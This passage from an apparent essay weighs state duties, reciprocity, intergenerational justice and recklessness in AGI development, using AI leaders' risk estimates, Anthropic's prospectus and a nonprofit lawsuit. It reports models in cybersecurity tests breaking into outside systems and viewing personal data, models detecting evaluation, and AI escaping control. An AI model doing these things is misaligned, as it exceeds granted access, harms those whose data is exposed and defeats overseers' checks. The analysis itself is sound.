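That uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from acting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). These plausible indications of risk are enough to require a government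 to investigate and take precautions, but they don't establish how strict those precautions must be.

The requirement of physical consequences is a more serious obstacle. The Commission added it to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy. The harm must result from the physical nature of the activity and not from a later policy decision. For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons might explode by accident, but not the risk that a government might use the weapons in a war.

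If a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen, the harm would depend on the terrorist's decision, so the articles might not apply. The case for applying them is stronger if an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down another country's power grid, because no person would have decided to cause the harm. Even then, a government could argue that the articles do not cover harm caused by instructions sent over a network, which are unlike fumes or floodwater.

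The rule in *Corfu Channel* has no such limit. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* reports that the Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025 and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, in charge. The description of her lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast raises the question of whether the Court has made possible a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. If it has, the articles' physical limit matters much less.

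If the articles apply, current American arrangements fall short of them. The White House accord is voluntary, requires no permits and leaves company boards to read the auditors' results. Under the articles, a developer could assess its own system, but the government would have to choose an authority to evaluate the assessment and accept responsibility for the conclusions. The assessment would have to consider people in other countries as well as those in the United States.

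Notification would be difficult because almost every country is likely to be affected. If only one country imposed a six-month wait, its companies could also lose their lead. That risk is a good reason for host states to adopt the same procedure together, but it does little to justify telling the other countries nothing.

In consultations, the United States could point to AGI's economic and medical benefits. Peru could reply that nobody can repair an extinction, and that narrower systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, might provide many of the benefits with much less risk. The articles assign no fixed weights to these considerations. If the talks failed, the United States could authorise development anyway, but it would still have to minimise the risk.

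### The argument from human rights

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden avoid the problem of physical consequences by relying on human rights. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that together with the right to life it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They add that most experts who warn of this risk say only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is highly probable. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly argues that people have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI. It also argues that a state may in some cases break international law by failing to protect civilians from non-state actors, which would probably include AI systems.

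The argument is strongest for people who live in the host state. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so the farmer's clearest claim would be against Peru, which can't regulate OpenAI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. A state could also satisfy a duty to regulate with rules much weaker than a ban.

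### How the duty differs from reciprocity

Suppose two countries each have a smelter near their shared border, and each sends the other the same amount of poisonous smoke. Under Fletcher's principle, neither would have a claim for damages, because the risks are reciprocal, but the no-harm principle would still require both to reduce the smoke. China could therefore invoke the no-harm principle against the United States even though Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI. Peru, which has no frontier developer, could invoke it too.

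Reciprocity still has a smaller role. The Commission regards states' effects on one another as tolerable below the level of significant harm, much as Fletcher expects people to put up with ordinary background risk. The complaining state's own domestic standards also matter. China could hardly insist that American companies take precautions it didn't require of its own, whereas Peru's complaint doesn't have this weakness.

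The principle protects more states than Fletcher's theory does, but the protection is weaker. Fletcher would not let benefits to society defeat a victim's claim to compensation, whereas under the articles the host state may weigh its own benefits against the danger to others. A host state that took all due care would not have broken its duty of prevention, even if a disaster happened. Fletcher would still require compensation if the risk was nonreciprocal, as do nuclear accident treaties, which make operators pay without proof of fault.

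### Enforcement and Britain's proposed compact

The Trail tribunal could decide the case only because both governments had agreed to arbitration. The International Court of Justice also needs the consent of the states in a dispute, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Both can veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. The articles provide for an impartial fact-finding commission, but its findings would not be binding.

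Peru's most realistic legal option is probably to persuade the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI, as the Assembly did on climate change. The request wouldn't require American or Chinese consent. The Court said in the climate opinion that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states, so even a state that has suffered no damage can demand that a breach stop. It is unclear whether this would apply to AI. In July 2026 the International Law Commission decided to study obligations of this kind.

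A new agreement could be more specific. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four proposed guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. Britain hopes to reach agreement during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

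The guardrails on openness and independent checks resemble the Commission's rules on notification and assessment, but they apply whether or not the harm is physical. The outline doesn't cover permits or what would happen if a developer failed a check. A non-binding compact could still have some legal effect, because the Court said non-binding standards can help determine how much care a state must take.

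Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law. But Britain hosts Google DeepMind, and a state's duty of care applies even before other states agree to act, though seeking agreement first may be politically sensible. Peru is not a member of the G20, so it will not take part in the negotiations unless Britain invites it.

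## Future generations, who can impose no risk in return

Governments can invite other countries to negotiate over AGI, but they can't invite people who will be born in 2400. Nor can those people vote, sue or retaliate today. Meyer (2008) points out in *Intergenerational Justice* that living people can harm remote future people, who have no comparable power over the living.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a community that buries its nuclear waste where there will be no earthquakes for the next few centuries. This is cheaper than the safe alternative, so people live somewhat better for the next hundred years. Their children and grandchildren are never in danger, but many centuries later, after the ground has shifted, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands.

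Under Fletcher's definition, buried waste that kills people in the distant future is a nonreciprocal risk, since those people never endangered the people who buried it. But by the same definition, every other risk to the distant future is nonreciprocal. Suppose someone plants an oak that might fall on a walker in 2300. Among contemporaries, a danger this ordinary would count as background risk, because people expose each other to such dangers. But the walker can't endanger the planter, so the planter seems to owe compensation.

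We could try to make risk between generations reciprocal by treating them as a single community. Oaks planted by our ancestors expose us to falling branches, as the oaks we plant will expose later people. Each generation could then impose about as much danger on its successors as it inherited. Nuclear waste would exceed that level, because nobody before the twentieth century left any. But once one generation had buried waste carelessly, this rule would let the next do the same. A fixed limit on each person's risk, like HSE's, works better because it can protect someone in 2400 as well as someone alive today.

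### Justice as exchange

Many political philosophers use "reciprocity" in a sense that implies the opposite conclusion. Fletcher's theory gives everyone a claim from the start. If justice is instead a kind of exchange, people acquire claims by having something to offer, and the unborn seem to have nothing to offer.

In "Justice as Reciprocity" (1979), the British political philosopher Brian Barry divided reciprocity into returning benefits, keeping agreements, and taking part in a practice of mutual aid. None of these gives people in 2400 a claim on us, because they have done nothing for us, have made no agreements with us, and can't help us if we get into trouble. Barry also doubted that receiving a gift creates duties to third parties, such as a duty to give others toffee apples after accepting one from a stranger. He concluded that reciprocity is only part of justice, and that a separate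 principle of equal opportunity must govern what one generation leaves to the next.

Defenders of indirect reciprocity think that some gifts create duties to third parties. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) sets out a version in which the present generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and must pass on at least as much capital as it inherited. Capital here includes institutions, culture and the environment as well as machines. Gosseries compares a generation that keeps everything for itself to a passenger who rides the railway without buying a ticket.

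This rule does little about the buried waste. Suppose the community inherited capital worth 100, and cheap power lets it pass on 110. Even if the distant danger reduces that by 1, the next generation receives more than the community did. The community has therefore met its obligation, even though its wealth does not protect the people who die in the earthquake.

Gosseries also objects that the rule can't explain why a first generation, which would have inherited nothing, shouldn't squander everything. The same problem applies to whatever each later generation invents, which it didn't inherit either. The rule also fits badly with how we treat contemporaries, since few people believe that society should care for someone with severe congenital disabilities only because she, or someone else, will give something in return.

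A different repair relies on the overlap between generations. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Joseph Heath recalls a debate with philosophers who thought that a society spanning many generations couldn't be a system of cooperation, because later people can't repay earlier ones. He answered with a result from game theory, that self-interested people in overlapping generations can keep cooperating even if the people they help never help them in return. Workers, for example, pay for the pensions of the old because they expect younger workers to pay for theirs.

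The chain can connect people who never meet. In an example from *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999), you can spend £10,000 or set it aside for a nephew. If you spend it, your daughter realises she can't count on him in her old age, so she saves her money for herself instead of using it to look after you. If your care would have cost more than £10,000, you lose by spending the money, and your nephew has in a sense punished you, even if you die before he is born.

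The threat works because the daughter loses something when you spend the money. The buried waste does not harm the community's children, so they have no reason of their own to punish their parents for it. They might still do so if they expected their own children to punish them for failing to, and so on through later generations. But an arrangement in which every generation ignored the waste would be just as stable, and easier for everyone who lives before the earthquake. Gosseries similarly warns that each generation could rationally follow a rule that gradually runs down resources.

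We may benefit from expecting future people to exist. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife*, an extract in Boston Review, that humanity's imminent disappearance would do more than the prospect of our own deaths to threaten our ability to lead lives we value. A researcher might see little point in starting work on a cure for cancer if there were soon to be no patients, and lenders would stop buying thirty-year bonds. This gives the living a selfish reason to care whether humanity has a future, but almost no selfish reason to care about a future earthquake that kills a few thousand people.

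### People who would not otherwise have existed

Parfit devised the earthquake example to raise another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

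Suppose the radiation kills its victims at about forty, with no earlier symptoms, and their lives until then are good. If the community had chosen the safe policy, these people would never have existed, so the risky policy was not worse for them. It is also hard to name anyone else for whom it was worse.

The problem doesn't affect Fletcher's comparison of risks, because the victims still die of radiation and still endangered nobody. But it undermines his remedy, because damages normally aim to put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong, and without this wrong the victims would never have existed. It is also a difficulty for anyone who thinks injustice needs an identifiable victim. Barry (1999), in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, notes that John Stuart Mill's definition of justice, which requires "some assignable person who is wronged", would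 make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks it would be a mistake to concede that the policy wrongs nobody, even if we still called it seriously wrong because it breaches a duty owed to no one in particular. As a contractualist, he asks whether the community could justify its policy to the people who would have to live with the danger. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) connects his view with the idea that we can wrong people without harming them. The community ignored the interests of whoever would be living above its waste, and it could have considered those interests without knowing who these people would be.

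The victims may have reason to reject the policy even though they owe their lives to it, because people can be glad of an event's consequences and still complain about how someone treated them. If a careless driver breaks a woman's leg and she meets her future husband in hospital, she may be glad on balance that the accident happened, but the driver still owes her compensation for the injury. A court that took this view of the earthquake could measure the victims' loss against an ordinary lifespan instead of against non-existence.

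The community would have to provide the money in advance. If the damage will be $10 billion in 300 years, and a fund grows by 2% a year after inflation, the community must set aside

$10,000,000,000 ÷ 1.02^300 ≈ $26 million

The fund is cheap only if nobody raids it and no war or financial collapse destroys it for three centuries. Safer burial depends less on other people's good behaviour.

### Extinction

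Gosseries separates the question of whether humanity should continue from the question of how to treat later generations fairly if it does. Theories of reciprocity address only the second question. If humanity died out next year, nobody would be alive in 2400 to suffer from radiation or inherit too little. The people killed would still have a complaint against whoever killed them.

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Unlike in extinction, others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

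In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, so for her extinction matters only because of what it does to people who exist. She argues that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account, and that someone who is never created has no interests and bears no burden. A violent extinction would still be a terrible wrong to its victims. But if everyone freely stopped having children, and the last people suffered no distress, her argument implies that nobody would be wronged.

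Beard and Kaczmarek object that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. They draw on a late paper by Parfit, who thought that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On this view, if we could give someone a good life and don't, we have failed to do something that would have been good for that person. Finneron-Burns worries that this kind of view leads to paralysis, because almost everything we do prevents some possible person from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims of possible people needn't be as strong as those of existing people.

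Their answer makes the claims believable but limits their weight. Contractualists compare objections one at a time, so a trillion weak claims count for no more than one, and a living person's fairly good reason not to have children could outweigh them all. Utilitarians avoid this by adding the lost lives together, but they then have trouble with bad futures. Owen Clifton, in a paper summarised by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. For example, 200 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of happiness each, have twice the total of one billion people at 100 units each, yet losing the utopia seems much worse.

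In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) proposes that humanity itself is valuable for its own sake, or has final value, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. Someone who values a great painting wants it to survive, but needn't want as many paintings as possible. Similarly, Frick can object to extinction without implying that people should have as many happy children as they can.

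Frick's view depends on what "humanity" means. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that the answer depends on what we value about humans. If we value reasoning and culture, another species with both might be an adequate successor. If we value the biological species, a few thousand people living in misery would preserve it. Frick's reason for preventing extinction may be strong, but it isn't a complaint that any person could make, so it doesn't show that extinction would be unfair to anyone besides the living.

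### Holding the world in trust

Trusteeship is closer to fairness. Barry describes the living as temporary custodians of the planet. As Gosseries notes, the Japanese constitution uses the idea of a trust between generations, and Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take its produce without damaging it, so someone who holds an orchard in usufruct may pick the apples but not cut down the trees.

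Trustees have duties to beneficiaries who do nothing for them in return, including people not yet born. If a trust is for someone's grandchildren, the trustee must look after the property for whichever grandchildren are born. Trusteeship therefore handles both the lack of reciprocity and most of the non-identity problem, and it forbids burying waste carelessly. Its weakness is that nobody appointed us as trustees. The best defence is probably that no generation made the land or the oceans, so none has a better claim to them than any other.

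Even a trustee isn't at fault if the grandchildren a trust is meant for are never born, because an ordinary trustee has no duty to produce beneficiaries. Extinction would likewise leave the trust without beneficiaries. A charitable trust can exist for a purpose, such as maintaining a cathedral, and perhaps we hold humanity's future in that way. But we would then have to explain why humanity's survival is a purpose worth serving, which brings us back to Frick.

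An existential catastrophe from AGI need not cause human extinction. If AI systems permanently disempowered every government, people born centuries later would live with the result though they never endangered a developer. By the reciprocity test, that risk is as one-sided as the risk from the buried waste. If AI systems killed everyone instead, the test would count only the complaints of people alive at the time, and nothing for the generations who would never exist.

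If every living person freely accepted the gamble that Bostrom compares to heart surgery, the developers could point to that consent, and Fletcher and Finneron-Burns would have little left to object to. Frick could still object that the living have no right to stake humanity's survival on longer lives for themselves. But nobody has asked the living, so the case against the developers doesn't yet depend on whether Frick is right.

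## What AI leaders' published risk estimates show about knowledge and excuse

Nobody has asked people alive today to accept the risk of developing AGI, but several people who run AI companies have said publicly how dangerous they think it is. These statements bear on fairness because Fletcher excuses people who impose a one-sided risk through unavoidable ignorance or under compulsion. Someone who has publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe will struggle to plead ignorance. Compulsion seems a more plausible excuse, since many developers say they can't stop while their rivals continue.

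### The estimates

| Speaker | Occasion | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Logan Bartlett's podcast, 2023 | something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | none given | 10% to 25% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios conference, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Abundance Summit, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | none given | about 10% or 20% |
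| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | BBC radio, December 2024 | human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | post on X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | more than 10% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | StrictlyVC interview, January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | none given | no figure |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Lex Fridman's podcast, July 2025 | catastrophe, not defined | none given | above zero, no figure |

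Averaging these figures makes no sense because the speakers were talking about different events. A future that goes "really, really badly" might include a lasting dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that most people survive. Amodei's 2023 estimate covered both people misusing AI and AI systems going wrong by themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", a narrower event than the one Amodei described.

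Hinton and Hubinger gave the most precise estimates, because each named both an outcome and a time span. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. On September 8, 2026, his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

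Altman and Hassabis have been vaguer about the risk, but in May 2023 both joined Amodei and Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton's estimate is weaker evidence of what companies know, because he gave it after leaving Google.

These estimates are all about AI in general. Amodei could consistently believe that there is a one in four chance of disaster and that Anthropic's work reduces that chance. A critic needs more specific evidence to show that a company knows its own work is dangerous.

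### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing the risks of buying them. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Most of them concern ordinary matters such as staff, regulation and the supply of computing power.

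In the best-known passage, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems developed or operated without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Because the warning is limited to systems without enough safeguards and oversight, a company could accept all of it and still think its own safeguards are good enough.

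*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

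Anthropic also acknowledged that its models can sometimes tell when researchers are evaluating them, which makes it harder to judge whether they are safe. The models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes a September draft in which Anthropic said that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". That statement is better evidence of what the company knew about its own work than any of the percentages.

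The prospectus also supports the earlier point about insurance. Nolan quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the same prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The prospectus is still stronger evidence than a remark on a podcast, because American law requires a company's chief executive and most of its directors to sign the registration statement that contains it. The warnings are therefore the company's own and not one employee's opinion.

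### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

American lawyers often classify states of mind using the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many states have copied its definitions into their own laws, though the code itself isn't law. The most culpable state of mind in section 2.02 is purpose, which doesn't apply here because no AI company is trying to cause a catastrophe.

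Three drivers can illustrate the other three grades. The first never has his brakes checked, and they fail. He may be negligent, because he should have been aware of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and wasn't. The second knows that her brakes might fail and drives down a steep street anyway. She may be reckless, because she "consciously disregards" such a risk. The third sees a crowd blocking the road and keeps going. He acts knowingly if he is practically certain that he will hit someone.

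Under the code, conduct is negligent or reckless only if it also deviates grossly from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave. Negligence is easier to prove in tort law, where any failure to take reasonable care is enough. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant was reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded other people's safety.

None of the estimates comes close to knowledge in this sense. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of disaster isn't practically certain of it. People who accuse AI companies of "knowingly" endangering the world usually mean that the companies are aware of the risk, and the code treats that awareness as part of recklessness.

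The statements also prove awareness better than they prove any other part of recklessness. Hubinger could hardly deny being aware that AI might kill everyone, and the prospectus makes a similar denial difficult for Anthropic. The statements considered here include nothing comparable published by Google or Meta, although Hassabis has acknowledged the danger.

Whether the risk is substantial depends partly on how bad the harm would be. The code sets no minimum probability. If Hubinger's 10% were divided equally among five companies, each would account for a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a court would be very unlikely to call that insubstantial. A company could still make the same argument as in the case of the car and the cliff, that it adds nothing to the total risk because its rivals would go ahead anyway.

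It is harder to decide whether the risk is "unjustifiable." The code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if the patient has no safer chance of survival. Bostrom compares AGI to surgery of this kind, so an AI company that accepted his argument could admit to an enormous risk and still deny being reckless. But surgeons normally get their patients' consent first, and in Bostrom's own models it is often better to delay AGI until it is safer.

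A company could also say that it doesn't disregard the risk, because it employs people to reduce it. That is relevant, but it also matters how much danger remains and whether it was reasonable to accept it. A driver who knows her brakes are bad isn't necessarily careful just because she drives slowly. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure doesn't show whether the company is careful enough, because some safety work needs little computing power. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence matters more.

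It also would not be enough for a company to be as careful as its rivals. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a negligence case, and a criminal conviction would require a much larger departure from proper conduct.

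The statements therefore give serious grounds for calling the people who gave high estimates reckless, but they don't prove it. Someone could agree with Hubinger about the danger and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

### The plea of ignorance

Fletcher's example of excusable ignorance is Smith, who sounded his car horn in the fog on Lake Erie. AI developers are more like rock blasters, who know their work is dangerous even if they can't predict a particular accident.

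Nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would happen, or whether its probability is 1% or 50%, as a developer could point out, but Smith didn't know he was endangering anyone. Someone who knows there is a danger but can't measure it has a reason to wait until they can measure it better. The ignorance is also partly avoidable, because a company can postpone building a system it doesn't yet know how to test.

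The excuse is better for people who contributed earlier. Hinton helped develop neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, in the 1980s. It would be unreasonable to expect him to have foreseen what companies would build forty years later, but someone starting a frontier AI company in 2026 doesn't have that excuse.

An executive who sincerely thinks that extinction is impossible is less likely to be reckless than Hubinger, because he isn't aware of the risk. But he can't call his ignorance unavoidable when newspapers report his competitors' warnings. He could argue that the warnings are mistaken, which would be denying that he imposes the risk. If he is right, that is a stronger reply than an excuse.

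### Whether competition is compulsion

Coxon argues that researchers at the leading companies see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc (2026) calls this "a trap" in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei similarly writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable".

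Anthropic faces real commercial pressure to keep releasing new models. Its draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. The Straits Times notes that the company released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Mowshowitz reads the final prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

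But Fletcher's example of compulsion is a taxi driver with a gun pointed at him. An AI company that slows down might lose customers, staff and perhaps the whole business. Its investors would lose money, but the law regularly expects companies to accept such losses rather than endanger other people. For example, a haulier can't excuse worn-out brakes by proving that a competitor would otherwise have won the contract.

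The Model Penal Code's defence of duress is similarly narrow. Section 2.09 requires the use or threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't resist, and competition is usually lawful. The defence is also unavailable to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was likely.

That second limit is especially awkward for AI companies because they chose to enter the race. Anthropic's founders say in their letter to prospective shareholders that they left OpenAI and started a rival largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, so they knew about the dangers when they began. Listing the company's shares was another choice, and it may increase the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, stock market analysts could consider Anthropic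 slow and "too safe", even if holding back was the right decision.

The founders' reason for entering the race supports a different defence. If several careless companies were going to build AGI anyway, adding a careful one might make a catastrophe less likely. This is an argument that the risk was worth running, so in Fletcher's terms it is a justification, not an excuse. The argument depends on whether the careful company reduces the danger, and a company that speeds up its rivals may increase the danger. Several companies can also make this argument about one another, though they can't all be the most careful. Fletcher wouldn't let the argument cancel the victims' claim to compensation, but he might consider it in deciding whether development should continue.

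Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is further evidence against compulsion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down on its own.

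Anthropic evidently thought it could survive a six-week delay, which is significant when rivals are only a few months away. The Straits Times also carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. These decisions suggest that companies have some freedom to slow down, but they don't show how much.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Developers could argue that one company therefore can't achieve much by stopping. They may be right, but a company that is able to stop isn't being forced to continue. The delay also counts against calling Anthropic reckless, since a company that gives up six weeks to improve safety isn't simply ignoring the risk.

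Individual employees have a better claim to the excuse than companies do, because they don't set the pace of the race. But a researcher can leave, as Coxon's resignation shows.

### How four nonprofits used the warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their complaint objects to an industry treating unsafe products as inevitable, especially "ones that could kill us all".

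The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to stop unlawful business practices. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their property, including computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and letting AI systems recursively improve themselves. They also say the danger has forced them to divert money and staff from other work, which is presumably meant to show that the companies have harmed them in particular.

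In such a case, the executives' warnings are evidence both that the danger exists and that the companies knew about it. They are evidence of danger because the people giving them understand the technology and would normally prefer their products to look safe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the allegation that the companies "knowingly" created technology with catastrophic risks. Plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law don't generally have to prove what a defendant knew, so the evidence of danger may matter more to the outcome, though the evidence of knowledge matters more to whether the companies have an excuse.

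Whether a court admits a warning as evidence can also depend on who gave it. Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements. California's Evidence Code applies this exception to an employee's statement only if the employer authorised the employee to speak about the subject. Amodei plainly speaks for Anthropic. Hubinger's post is less certain to qualify because he was giving a personal opinion, although he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

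Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the plaintiffs' examples of AI systems getting around safety controls credible but considers their claims about existential threats speculative. The executives' estimates give those claims some support, but only as opinions. If five executives rely on the same arguments and experiments, their agreement adds little evidence.

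The companies didn't immediately respond to Swenson's requests for comment. As of November 13, none had filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled on the allegations.

### Loose numbers and sincere mistakes

The estimates are loose judgments, and a speaker who answers "10% or 20%" on stage probably hasn't calculated anything. Hassabis declined to give a number because it would suggest more precision than anyone has. That imprecision is a good reason not to treat Amodei's 25% as a measurement or conclude from it that he is more worried than Hubinger.

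The imprecision of the estimates is a weaker reason to ignore them altogether. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, not an accurate figure. If Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the danger would still be about ten times HSE's yearly limit for the public. Imprecision would clear a company of recklessness only if the true risk might be hundreds of times smaller than estimated and the company had good reason to think so.

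AI leaders can also be sincere about the risk and still be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents based on language models could by themselves become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. In *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, he suggests that leaders such as Altman and Amodei hold a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, their fears reflect that ideology more than the technology itself.

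Belief alone doesn't create a risk. A man who is convinced for no good reason that his gentle dog will kill someone doesn't endanger the neighbours by keeping it. The estimates are therefore much better evidence of what the companies' leaders think than of how dangerous AI is. The incidents in which models broke into real systems are more useful evidence of the danger, though they involved nothing like extinction.

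### Marketing and silence

Some people also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. The State of AI observes that talking about existential risk has helped Anthropic present itself as the safety-conscious company. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt and says executives express more fear in private. He gave up his job, so he had less reason than most to advertise the company, but outsiders can't check what he heard.

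The prospectus is harder to dismiss as advertising because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. They can also sue over omissions, though, which encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. The directors therefore don't necessarily consider a listed danger likely, but they would find it difficult to claim later that nobody had thought of it.

If AI leaders issued their public warnings only as marketing, they might escape the charge of recklessness because they didn't believe in the risk. But they would have to admit to frightening the public for commercial advantage. It would also be odd to let a company attract customers and investors by seeming to take the danger seriously, and then accept its claim that it never did.

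The most practical objection is that companies punished for candour would learn to keep quiet. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) presents a satirical prospectus in which a company lists its employees' freedom to post warnings online as a business risk. Experimental evidence also supports the worry. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished car makers more severely when the companies had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it. Such verdicts could discourage companies from doing the analysis.

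Companies have the most to gain from avoiding knowledge of a risk if liability depends on recklessness, because a company can't consciously disregard a risk it doesn't know about. Ignorance would help less under a negligence standard, because a court would ask what a reasonable developer should have known. It would help even less under Fletcher's test. He would call the risk nonreciprocal whatever the developer believed, and he excuses only ignorance that the developer couldn't have avoided.

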